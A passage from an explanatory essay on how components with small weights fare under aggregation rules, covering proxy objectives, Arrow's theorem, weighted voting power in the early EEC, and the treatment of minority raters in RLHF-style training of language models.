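| Side door | £6,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Front door | £20,000 | 1 | 1 |

All three ramps tie on the stated criterion, so the cost decides between them. This reverses the tie-breaking of a lexical ordering, since the *larger* objective now breaks the smaller one's ties. If the utility of money falls by 1 for every £1 million spent, the weighted sum makes these choices:

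| Weight on access | Choice with access as stated | Choice with access as wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No ramp | No ramp |
| 0.1% | No ramp | No ramp |
| 1% | Back door | Side door |
| 5% | Back door | Front door |
| 50% | Back door | Front door |

Residents can get poor access either because access has a low weight or because the criterion for it is wrong. If the criterion is right, a low weight leads to a compromise, and raising the weight improves access. Raising it from 1% to 50% changes nothing under the wrong criterion, because the back-door ramp already gets a full score.

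Looking at more options can also make the result worse. Suppose an architect finds a £500 ramp that leads to a door at the foot of a staircase. The ramp meets the stated criterion, so the council will build it. If the council scored the kind of access people wanted, it would have no reason to build that ramp. Using the wrong criterion is harmless if the larger objective happens to favour what people wanted, for instance if the front-door ramp is also the cheapest. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares applies this kind of reasoning to an AI with a slight concern for human welfare.

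### Leaving an objective out

The council's criterion omits ease of entry, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a person gives a powerful robot an objective that leaves out some of what the person cares about. They call this incomplete objective a *proxy*.

In their model, the person's utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. The proxy rises with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. A resource constraint limits the feasible states, and lowering any attribute frees resources that can raise another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in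 the proxy.

An omitted attribute can reach its floor without disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is disastrous. Suppose that for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person below any given level of utility, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

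The condition excludes cases in which gains in one attribute can always make up for losses in another. For example, if the person's utility is A + B and the two attributes share a budget of 10, a robot that lowers B to −20 and raises A to 30 leaves the person's utility at 10. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the gain in utility per unit of the constraint that the attribute uses. Compactness holds if utility and the constraint are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, and the rate at which each attribute uses up the constraint has a positive lower limit.

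The theorem covers only proxies that ignore at least one attribute entirely. To see what a small positive weight changes, suppose the person's utility is −e^(−A) − e^(−B), which falls steeply when either attribute is low. The budget is again 10, and B can't fall below −20.

| What the robot maximises | A | B | The person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own utility | 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| The same, with B's term multiplied by 0.01 | 7.3 | 2.7 | −0.07 |
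| The same, with B's term multiplied by 10⁻⁶ | 11.9 | −1.9 | −6.7 |
| A + 0.01B | 30 | −20 | −485 million |
| A alone | 30 | −20 | −485 million |

If the robot uses the right curve for B, even a weight of one in a million prevents the collapse, because B's marginal value rises as B becomes scarce. But if the robot uses a straight line for B, a weight of 0.01 is no better than zero, because a linear sum again gives A as much as possible. Lowering B's floor to −30 doesn't change the first three rows but makes the last two more than twenty thousand times worse.

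A small weight may also have little effect when there is no collapse to prevent. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a website's designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the ideal is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement reaches about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. Giving diversity and wellbeing a weight of 0.01 each, relative to 1 for the others, raises the total only to 14.3.

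The theorem's assumption about resources can also fail. If people stop visiting a website that makes them miserable, cutting wellbeing eventually cuts advertising revenue too. Maximising revenue then requires preserving some wellbeing, even though the objective doesn't include it. This protects wellbeing only up to the level that revenue requires, and only while the website needs human visitors.

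Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. A robot that keeps every omitted attribute at its current level can't cause the collapse, but such a robot is hard to build because the set of attributes it must not affect is large and unknown. The person can instead keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step makes the person better off until the sensitivities of the most important attributes are equal. The person could therefore leave out an attribute that matters little now, provided she notices when it becomes scarce and can still change the robot's objective.

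## What social choice theorems and voting weights imply

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that an acceptable aggregation rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all if it can use only people's rankings of the options. Later economists worked out which rules become possible when more information is available. Several of their conditions protect a component with a small weight, but usually less than one would expect.

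### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's framework starts with a list of rankings, one for each person and possibly with ties, and looks for a rule that turns any such list into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
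- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

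To see why, consider a set of people who always get their way when they agree. By weak Pareto, the whole group is such a set. Suppose that a smaller one consists of the Reds and the Blues, and that people rank three options as follows:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Reds | x, y, z |
| Blues | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

The Reds and the Blues both rank y above z, so the group does too. If the group also ranks y above x, the Blues get their way on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, it ranks x at least as high as y and therefore above z, so the Reds get their way on x and z against everyone else.

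A side that gets its way on one pair of options then gets its way on every pair. Suppose the Reds get their way on x over z, and take any other option w. If the Reds rank x, z, w in that order and everyone else puts z above both x and w, the group puts x above z, and z above w by weak Pareto. It therefore puts x above w, however the others rank those two. Similar steps cover every pair, so either the Reds or the Blues always get their way without anyone else's support. We can keep splitting the side that gets its way until it contains one person, who is a dictator.

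None of the conditions requires the rule to treat people equally, so the theorem still applies when the weights are unequal. If people vote on each pair of options with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the first person is a dictator. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two people outvote the third, and the group's preferences can be circular, as they were in the parliament of moral views.

The *Borda count*, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking, avoids dictators and cycles but violates independence. As a result, the number of other options can determine whether an objective with a small weight affects the choice between two options. Suppose objective A has a weight of 0.99 and ranks the direct road one place above the detour, while B has a weight of 0.01 and ranks the detour first and the direct road last. On a list of 10 roads, A gives the direct road a lead of 0.99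 points and B gives the detour a lead of 0.09, so the direct road scores higher. On a list of 101 roads, B's lead for the detour grows to 1.00, so the detour scores higher.

We could also require only that strict preferences be transitive, instead of requiring a full ranking. Then x can tie with y, and y with z, even though x is better than z. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this leaves only oligarchies. The group strictly prefers an option whenever all the oligarchs do, and never goes against any oligarch's strict preference. If A and B are the oligarchs, B has a veto even if people care very little about it. But A has a veto too, so when A favors one road and B the other, the rule treats the roads as equally good and the council can't use it to choose between them.

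### Serial dictatorship

When Arrow's dictator is indifferent between two options, other people's preferences can still determine the group's ranking. A *serial dictatorship* is a lexical ordering of people instead of goals. It goes down a fixed list of people until it reaches someone with a strict preference, and adopts that preference.

This rule meets every condition except nondictatorship. It always produces a ranking, just as alphabetical order always ranks words. It satisfies independence because the group's ranking of x and y is set by the first person on the list who isn't indifferent between them, and we only need to know how people rank x and y to find that person. It even satisfies *strong Pareto*, which requires the group to prefer x to y if someone does and nobody prefers y. In that case, the first person with a strict preference must prefer x, so the group does too.

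How often a person far down the list decides depends on how often everyone above is indifferent. Suppose each person likes or dislikes each option with equal probability, independently of everyone else. The person at the top is indifferent in half of all pairs, so the second person decides a quarter of them, and the tenth decides about one in a thousand. If people instead rate each option from one to five stars at random, the tenth person decides about one pair in 2.4 million. If the person at the top is never indifferent, that person decides every pair.

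### Criteria in place of voters

The proof doesn't depend on whose rankings the rule combines, so someone who ranks flats by price, size and location faces the same formal problem as a group of three voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the framework to industrial decisions in 1986, and other researchers have applied it to engineering design. In 1954, Kenneth May used it to explain why individuals in experiments often had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. People may prefer whichever of two options is better on more criteria, in effect taking a majority vote among the criteria.

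Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of choosing between scientific theories by their fit to the data, simplicity and scope. Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, agrees that the impossibility comes from a problem with information, but disagrees that the problem lies in the information that goes into the rule. Michael Morreau has given a reason to think that the theorem doesn't apply to theory choice. Jacob Stegenga argues that the theorem also limits how scientists can combine different kinds of evidence, but Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer reply that not every list of rankings can arise when they do.

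In the 1980s, the philosopher Susan Hurley made a related objection: unlike a voter, who may change her mind about two candidates, a moral criterion can rank given options only one way, so the rule needn't work for every possible list of rankings. This seems right for a single decision. An agent that wants one rule for many decisions will meet many different lists, but its options will also change between decisions, while Arrow's framework keeps them fixed.

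Some versions of the theorem need only one list of rankings. Robert Parks published one in 1976, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently. These versions replace independence with *neutrality*. Under neutrality, if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the group must also rank the two pairs the same way.

A neutral rule that uses only rankings can't give an objective a small weight, as the council's choice of road shows. With weights of 0.99 on travel time and 0.01 on the wood, the council accepted a detour that lowered the value of travel time by 0.005, but would have rejected one that lowered it by 0.01. In both cases, the direct route is better for travel time and the detour is better for the wood, so a neutral rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike. It can only always favour travel time, always favour the wood or always declare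 a tie.

One argument for independence also has less force for a single agent. Iain McLean argues that voting methods should satisfy independence because those that violate it tend to let people gain by misreporting their preferences. A person weighing her own goals has no voters who could misreport, so she could use the Borda count without worrying about manipulation, although she would still have to justify her list of options.

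### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended the framework to rules that use utilities, and found that using them doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can compare them between people.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain why. Independence restricts the rule to the two options it is ranking. If the unit and zero point of each person's utility are arbitrary, two numbers reveal only which option the person prefers, because a change of unit can make the gap between them as large or small as we like.

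They then prove which rules are possible under different kinds of comparison. Every rule in the table also satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and strong Pareto.

| What we can compare between people | Further conditions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | Anonymity | Sum with equal weights |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |

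*Anonymity* means that the ranking stays the same if people swap utilities. *Separability* means that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking. *Leximin* prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off, whoever that person is. If they tie, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. *Minimal equity* rules out only leximax, which starts with the best-off person.

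An example shows why these conditions lead to ranking options by total utility. One option gives Ann 7 and Bob 1, and another gives Ann 3 and Bob 5. By anonymity, the first is as good as giving Ann 1 and Bob 7. Since only gains and losses are comparable, we can subtract the same amount from one person's utility in both options without changing the ranking. Subtracting 1 from Ann and 5 from Bob turns (1, 7) and (3, 5) into (0, 2) and (2, 0). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original options are too. The same method works for any two options with equal totals, and strong Pareto then implies that a higher total is better.

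If we can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains, the rule can't balance a small gain for one person against a large loss for another. Suppose two people disagree about two options, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two people is worse off than the other under both options. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the rule must either always side with the worse-off person in such cases or always side with the better-off person. Hammond (1979) shows in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that if choices between two people are always equitable in some sense, all social choices are equitable in the same sense.

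A rule that always favours the worse-off person can have extreme consequences. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have utilities of 1, 10 and 10. Under this rule, raising Ann to 1.5 and lowering Bob to 5 is an improvement, since Cara is unaffected. Raising Ann to 2 and lowering Cara to 5 is then another improvement. Together, these changes take 10 units from Bob and Cara to give Ann one. With enough smaller steps, taking 5 units from each of a million people to give Ann a millionth of a unit would also count as an improvement.

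Leximin protects whichever component is worst off, which may not be the one with a small weight. If A and B share one unit of a resource and have linear utilities, leximin gives each of them half, even if the agent cares 99 times as much about A. Multiplying each utility by its weight before applying leximin gives B 99% of the resource, because B's weighted utility, 0.01*x* (where *x* is B's share), stays below A's until that point. Caring less about B therefore increases its share. Dividing by the weights instead gives B 1%.

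When both gains and levels are comparable, the sum and leximin both satisfy all the conditions in the table. d'Aspremont and Gevers asked which other rules do. Gevers and Deschamps (1978) showed in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* that any such rule must agree with the sum whenever two options have different totals.

The weighted Nash product also avoids the dictatorship result, and its choice does not depend on the units. It avoids the result because the fallback gives each component's scale a meaningful zero and the rule considers only options that leave no component below that zero.

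These results don't show how to make the comparisons. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) reviews several attempts, including a proposal to count the smallest differences that a person can notice. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected with an example of two voters and 100 candidates. One voter cares about a single issue and sorts the candidates into two groups, while the other sorts them into 100 ranks. If they disagree about which of two candidates is better, the single-issue voter notices one step between them and the other voter may notice 99, but that doesn't mean the second voter feels more strongly. If an agent compared its goals in this way, a goal with 100 ranks and a weight of 0.01 could exactly balance a yes-or-no goal with a weight of 0.99.

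### How much each condition protects

Suppose B is the component with the smallest weight. The table shows how little a rule can do for B while still meeting various conditions.

| Conditions | The least that the rule must do for B |
|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Nothing |
| Strong Pareto | Let B break ties |
| Strong Pareto and continuity | Let a gain for B outweigh some loss elsewhere, however tiny |
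| Strong Pareto, independence, comparable gains and anonymity | Give B the same weight as every other component |

*Continuity* here means that if one option is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in anyone's utility. (Harsanyi's theorem used a similar condition for probabilities.) If B gains one unit and nothing else changes, strong Pareto makes this an improvement. Continuity means it is still an improvement if A loses a small enough amount. B can therefore change the choice even when the options aren't tied for A. But the conditions put no lower limit on how small A's loss must be, and it could be a trillionth of a unit.

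Continuity also excludes leximin, which ranks (1, 100) above (1, 2) but below (1.000001, 2). It would do the same with any number greater than 1 in place of 1.000001, however close to 1. Ranking options by the worst-off person alone would be continuous, but it would treat (1, 100) and (1, 2) as equally good and so violate strong Pareto. If gains and levels are both comparable, the sum is the only rule that satisfies continuity and the other conditions.

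Anonymity is the only condition in the table that prevents B's weight from being extremely small. Without it, comparable gains allow a weighted sum with any positive weights, or a serial dictatorship. d'Aspremont refers readers to Kevin Roberts's 1980 papers for more general results of this kind. If we also replace strong Pareto with weak Pareto, some weights can be zero.

Even with anonymity, B may get nothing. In the charity fund, all hundred members had the same weight, but the sum of utilities was still highest when the library got no money. Anonymity is also hard to defend for goals, since a faint wish would count as much as a lifelong ambition.

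A rule can also avoid Arrow's impossibility while doing very little for a minority. Suppose people grade each option on a shared scale from "terrible" to "excellent", and the group ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But if three people grade one option "good", "good" and "terrible", and another "good", "good" and "excellent", both medians are "good". The options tie, even though the third person strongly prefers the second option and nobody prefers the first.

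### Weight and voting power

A committee that votes yes or no can give each member a number of votes and pass a proposal if the votes in favour reach a threshold. Suppose some of the other members vote yes. A member is *decisive* if the proposal then fails without her support and passes with it. With *n* members, there are 2^(*n* − 1) possible sets of other members who might vote yes. The *Banzhaf index*, also called the Penrose–Banzhaf index, measures a member's power as

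(number of these sets for which she is decisive) / 2^(*n* − 1).

If all the others decide by tossing coins, this is the probability that her vote changes the result.

| Weights | Threshold | Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | More than half | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | More than half | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | More than half | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Two thirds | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

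In the first row, the largest member wins every vote, so neither the member with 30% nor the one with 10% has any power. In the second and third rows, any two members can pass a proposal, so a weight of 0.02 gives as much power as a weight of 0.49. With the threshold raised to two thirds, the member with 60% needs the support of either of the other two.

Kira's credences in four moral views were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the views voted on proposals by simple majority, their voting power indices would be 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the view with 20% credence would have the same power as the view with 30%. Newberry and Ord's parliament works differently, because its delegates bargain believing that each has a chance of deciding the result.

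The Banzhaf index treats every combination of other members' votes as equally likely, but in practice, where a member's preference lies relative to the others' can matter more than her weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa bear wants it hot, Mama bear wants it cold and Baby bear wants it warm. If the parents each have a weight of 0.495 and Baby has 0.01, warm beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and beats cold with the votes of Papa and Baby. Baby therefore gets its favourite with 1% of the weight. If Baby wanted the porridge even colder than Mama does, Mama would be in the middle and get her way.

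A voter can always be on the winning side without having any power. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three, he and his neighbour always form a majority, so the committee shares all his strict preferences. He counts as a dictator by Arrow's definition although he only follows other people. Similarly, a goal can do well in every decision because it happens to agree with a more important one, and its success is then little evidence of how it would fare if the two conflicted.

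### Luxembourg's vote

From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community used weighted voting for most of its decisions. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. When the treaty required a proposal from the European Commission, the Council needed 12 of the 17 votes to adopt it. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

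*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Luxembourg had no power only in decisions on Commission proposals, though textbooks often conclude that it had none in any decision. For other decisions by weighted voting, the Council needed 12 votes and the approval of at least four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes together but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

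The paper also considers what would happen if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by a majority among themselves and then always voted together. The table gives each country's Banzhaf index as a fraction of the 32 possible sets of other countries.

| Country | Share of the votes | Commission proposals | Other weighted decisions | Commission proposals, with the three voting together |
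|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 23.5% each | 10/32 | 9/32 | 12/32 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 11.8% each | 6/32 | 7/32 | 6/32 |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 1/32 | 6/32 |

With joint voting, Luxembourg decides the three countries' position whenever Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which has probability 1/2 if they toss coins. The bloc's five votes are decisive when exactly two of the three large countries are in favour, which has probability 3/8. Luxembourg's probability of being decisive is the product, 3/16 or 6/32. It would have as much power as Belgium, and Belgium would lose nothing on this measure.

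*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* concludes that Luxembourg was not powerless. The three countries had a long history of close cooperation, which makes joint voting plausible, though the calculation assumes they voted together every time. There is also evidence that Luxembourg had influence that no index measures. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, mediated. The compromise he proposed in effect gave each country a veto when its vital interests were at stake, however few votes it had.

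A small change to the threshold would also have made a large difference. If 11 votes had been enough for Commission proposals, Luxembourg's index would have been 6/32, the same as Belgium's, even without joint voting. A small member's power therefore depends on the threshold and the other members' weights as well as its own. Systems such as storable votes can also help give a small member some power.

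### The size of a weight

None of these theorems determines how large a weight should be. Anonymity makes the weights equal, but only on a scale that already defines which gains are the same size. The Banzhaf index measures how much power a weight gives a member, but not how much power the member should have.

For an agent with several goals, strong Pareto and continuity allow a huge range of weights. A weighted sum satisfies both conditions whether B's weight is one in a million or one in a trillion. When B needed only a few billionths of the budget, a weight of one in a million was enough to satisfy it almost completely, but with a weight of one in a trillion it got nothing.

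## Minority raters in the training of language models

When a developer trains a language model on people's judgements, a group's weight usually comes from its share of the raters. Researchers have compared several aggregation rules by measuring how well the trained model serves a given group, mostly with small models and simulated raters.

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to a prompt and pick one. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. Raters often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects with trained labelers.

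### From comparisons to answers

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y is

e^(r_X) / (e^(r_X) + e^(r_Y)),

where r_X and r_Y are the rewards. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X, and the developer pools all their choices. The best fit sets this probability to 0.6, so the reward gap r_X − r_Y is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The fit would be the same if every rater wavered and picked X 60% of the time.

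The next stage adjusts the *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each answer. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a strength λ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from Y to X makes no difference, which gives

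odds of X against Y = starting odds × e^((r_X − r_Y)/λ).

If the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer, the odds against Y are 1.5^(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1, the odds are 3 to 2 and the rule is proportional, since Y gets 40% of the answers, the same as its share of the raters. At a strength of 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the rule is nearly majoritarian, with Y getting 1.7% of the answers. Without any penalty, Y gets none.

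The starting policy matters too:

| Y's share before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 13% |

The first row matches what the weighted sum gave an objective with a 40% weight when utilities were logarithmic, square roots, or powers with an exponent of 0.9. The formula is the same, with λ in place of 1 − *r*.

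### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which minority preferences have virtually no effect on training. This can happen even with a perfect reward model, because an answer that has almost no probability before this training will remain very unlikely afterward unless its reward is very high.

They tested this on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two responses to each prompt. The starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is part of the cause. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens* (words or parts of words), so if each extra token halves it, a response with ten more tokens is about a thousand times less likely. The experiment may therefore overstate the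 loss of minority opinions, since a model can express two views equally often and still give very different probabilities to two particular sentences.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(reward), so Y gets 40% regardless of the starting policy. But the bonus encouraged gibberish. On OPT-1.3B, *perplexity*, a measure that is usually low for fluent text, rose from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to over 2,300. A second version applies the bonus only to responses with a high enough probability under the starting model. This version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Matching the reward model helps a minority only if the reward model represents that minority properly.

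### What pooled comparisons leave out

With more than two answers, the reward model may not match the majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters compare random pairs, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which here is an answer's average probability of being preferred to another answer.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and 40% in the order Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of raters against each of the other answers, so its average is 60%. Y wins only 40% against X, but everyone prefers it to Z, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although most raters prefer X. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, X would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

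Pooling also discards the strength of preferences. In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. 80% of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose other content is worth 0.05 to each of these users, while information about the grant is worth 0.9 to each of the remaining 20%. The grant information has an average value of 0.18 and the other content 0.04, so a weighted sum would favour the grant. But 80% of the comparisons go against it. If the model starts out equally likely to give either content and the penalty strength is 0.1, the odds against mentioning the grant after training are about a million to one.

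### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed how badly a single reward model can represent a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

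Their alternative groups raters by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. It then repeatedly updates the policy in favour of whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. This is a *maximin* rule, which, like leximin, ignores group size.

They trained Tulu2-7B with both methods on three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was larger in the uneven mix.

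| Pair of groups | Single reward, raters 10 to 1 | Single reward, raters 1 to 1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% / 45% | 56% / 52% | 58% / 60% |
| Second | 54% / 46% | 54% / 54% | 55% / 56% |
| Third | 56% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 58% / 56% |

The maximin models learned from an even mix of raters, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the smaller group gains between 2 and 8 percentage points. The larger apparent gain of 10 to 15 points, with no apparent loss to the larger group, comes from a less fair comparison. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

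The small loss probably also depends on what the groups wanted. In an earlier experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked short ones, and a review can be both. If the groups want incompatible answers and each rater values only her favourite, maximin has the same drawback as the egalitarian rule for dividing a club's time. With groups of 99% and 1%, average utility falls from 0.99 under majority rule to 0.5 under maximin.

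### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether these training methods even serve users well on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that measures how reliably she picks the answer with the higher utility for her. If she picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

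The worst case for any method is a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose 10.5% of users get 1 from answer *a* and 0 from every other answer, while the rest get 0 from *a* and 0.05 from each of the others. The average utility of *a* is then 0.105, compared with 0.045 for each other answer. The minority picks *a* 99% of the time, while the majority hardly cares and picks it 44% of the time, so *a* wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can find *a* among a hundred answers except by luck.

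More extreme versions of this example show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in pairwise comparisons, so it guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Asking each user several questions might improve on this, since a method could notice that the same people keep choosing *a*.

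RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 5.5. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, the mistake favours a *minority*. We can put numbers to it:

| Answer | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average |
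|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose nearly all comparisons involve *c*. Then *b* beats *c* 4.9% of the time, because of the minority, and *a* beats *c* 4.6% of the time, so *b* gets a higher reward than *a*. If the starting policy almost never produces *c* and training can't move it far enough to change that, RLHF chooses *b*, even though *a* is five times as good on average.

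These results are theoretical, and low distortion does not protect minorities. When 60% of raters prefer X to Y, Nash learning always gives X unless a limit on the policy prevents it. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.

### Shares in proportion to the raters

Random dictatorship would give each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to determine those shares. Suppose half the raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and the other half in the order Z, Y, X. The raters split evenly on every pair, and Y is nobody's favourite. If the rankings are instead Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, the raters still split evenly on every pair, but now X is nobody's favourite.

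The comparisons do limit the share of raters who can like an answer best. If only 40% of raters prefer Y to X, at most 40% can like Y best. Kim and colleagues' method finds the lowest percentage that each answer gets against any rival, and makes the answers' probabilities proportional to these percentages. If 60% of raters rank the answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then X gets 60%, Y gets 40% and Z gets nothing. If two equal groups rank the three answers in opposite orders, every pair splits evenly and each answer gets a third. Each group's favorite then gets only two thirds of its proportional share, which is half.

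Proportionality is measured here by the smallest ratio of an answer's probability to the share of raters who like it best. A ratio of 1 is perfect. With *M* answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee a ratio above 2/*M*, which is 0.1 for twenty answers. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative.

Four experiments used win rates to measure the loss this causes. The first took its comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and its *win rate* is how often a rater prefers the policy's film to one picked at random. The other three trained Qwen2.5-3B and measured the win rate against the untrained model. The standard method was RLHF for the films and, for the language model, a variant without a separate reward model.

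| Test | Standard method: win rate, ratio | Proportional method: win rate, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Films, human rankings | 78%, 0 | 60%, 0.49 |
| Favourite colours, 1,000 simulated raters | 86%, 0 | 62%, 0.09 |
| Level of expertise in answers, GPT-4.1 as rater | 77%, 0.13 | 76%, 0.14 |
| Style of answers, GPT-4.1 as rater | 85%, 0.38 | 84%, 0.50 |

For films, the proportional method lost almost two thirds of the standard method's advantage over a random choice. But it gave every group at least about half its proportional share, while the standard method left some groups with nothing. In the last two tests, the proportional method did about one percentage point worse than the standard method, but it brought little improvement in the expertise test. Kim and colleagues think noise in GPT-4.1's labels partly hid the trade-off, and they describe their results as initial evidence that the method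 scales.

The method reduces the gain from misreporting, but its worst-case guarantee is weak. For a group with 1% of the raters, the proof shows only that misreporting cannot raise the probability of the group's favourite above 50.5%.

### Different answers for different groups

Much of the conflict disappears if the model can give different people different answers. Chatbots with user accounts often have information about the person asking. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information to train one policy whose answers depend on which groups the user belongs to. The groups may overlap, so a user can be both over 65 and a coffee expert.

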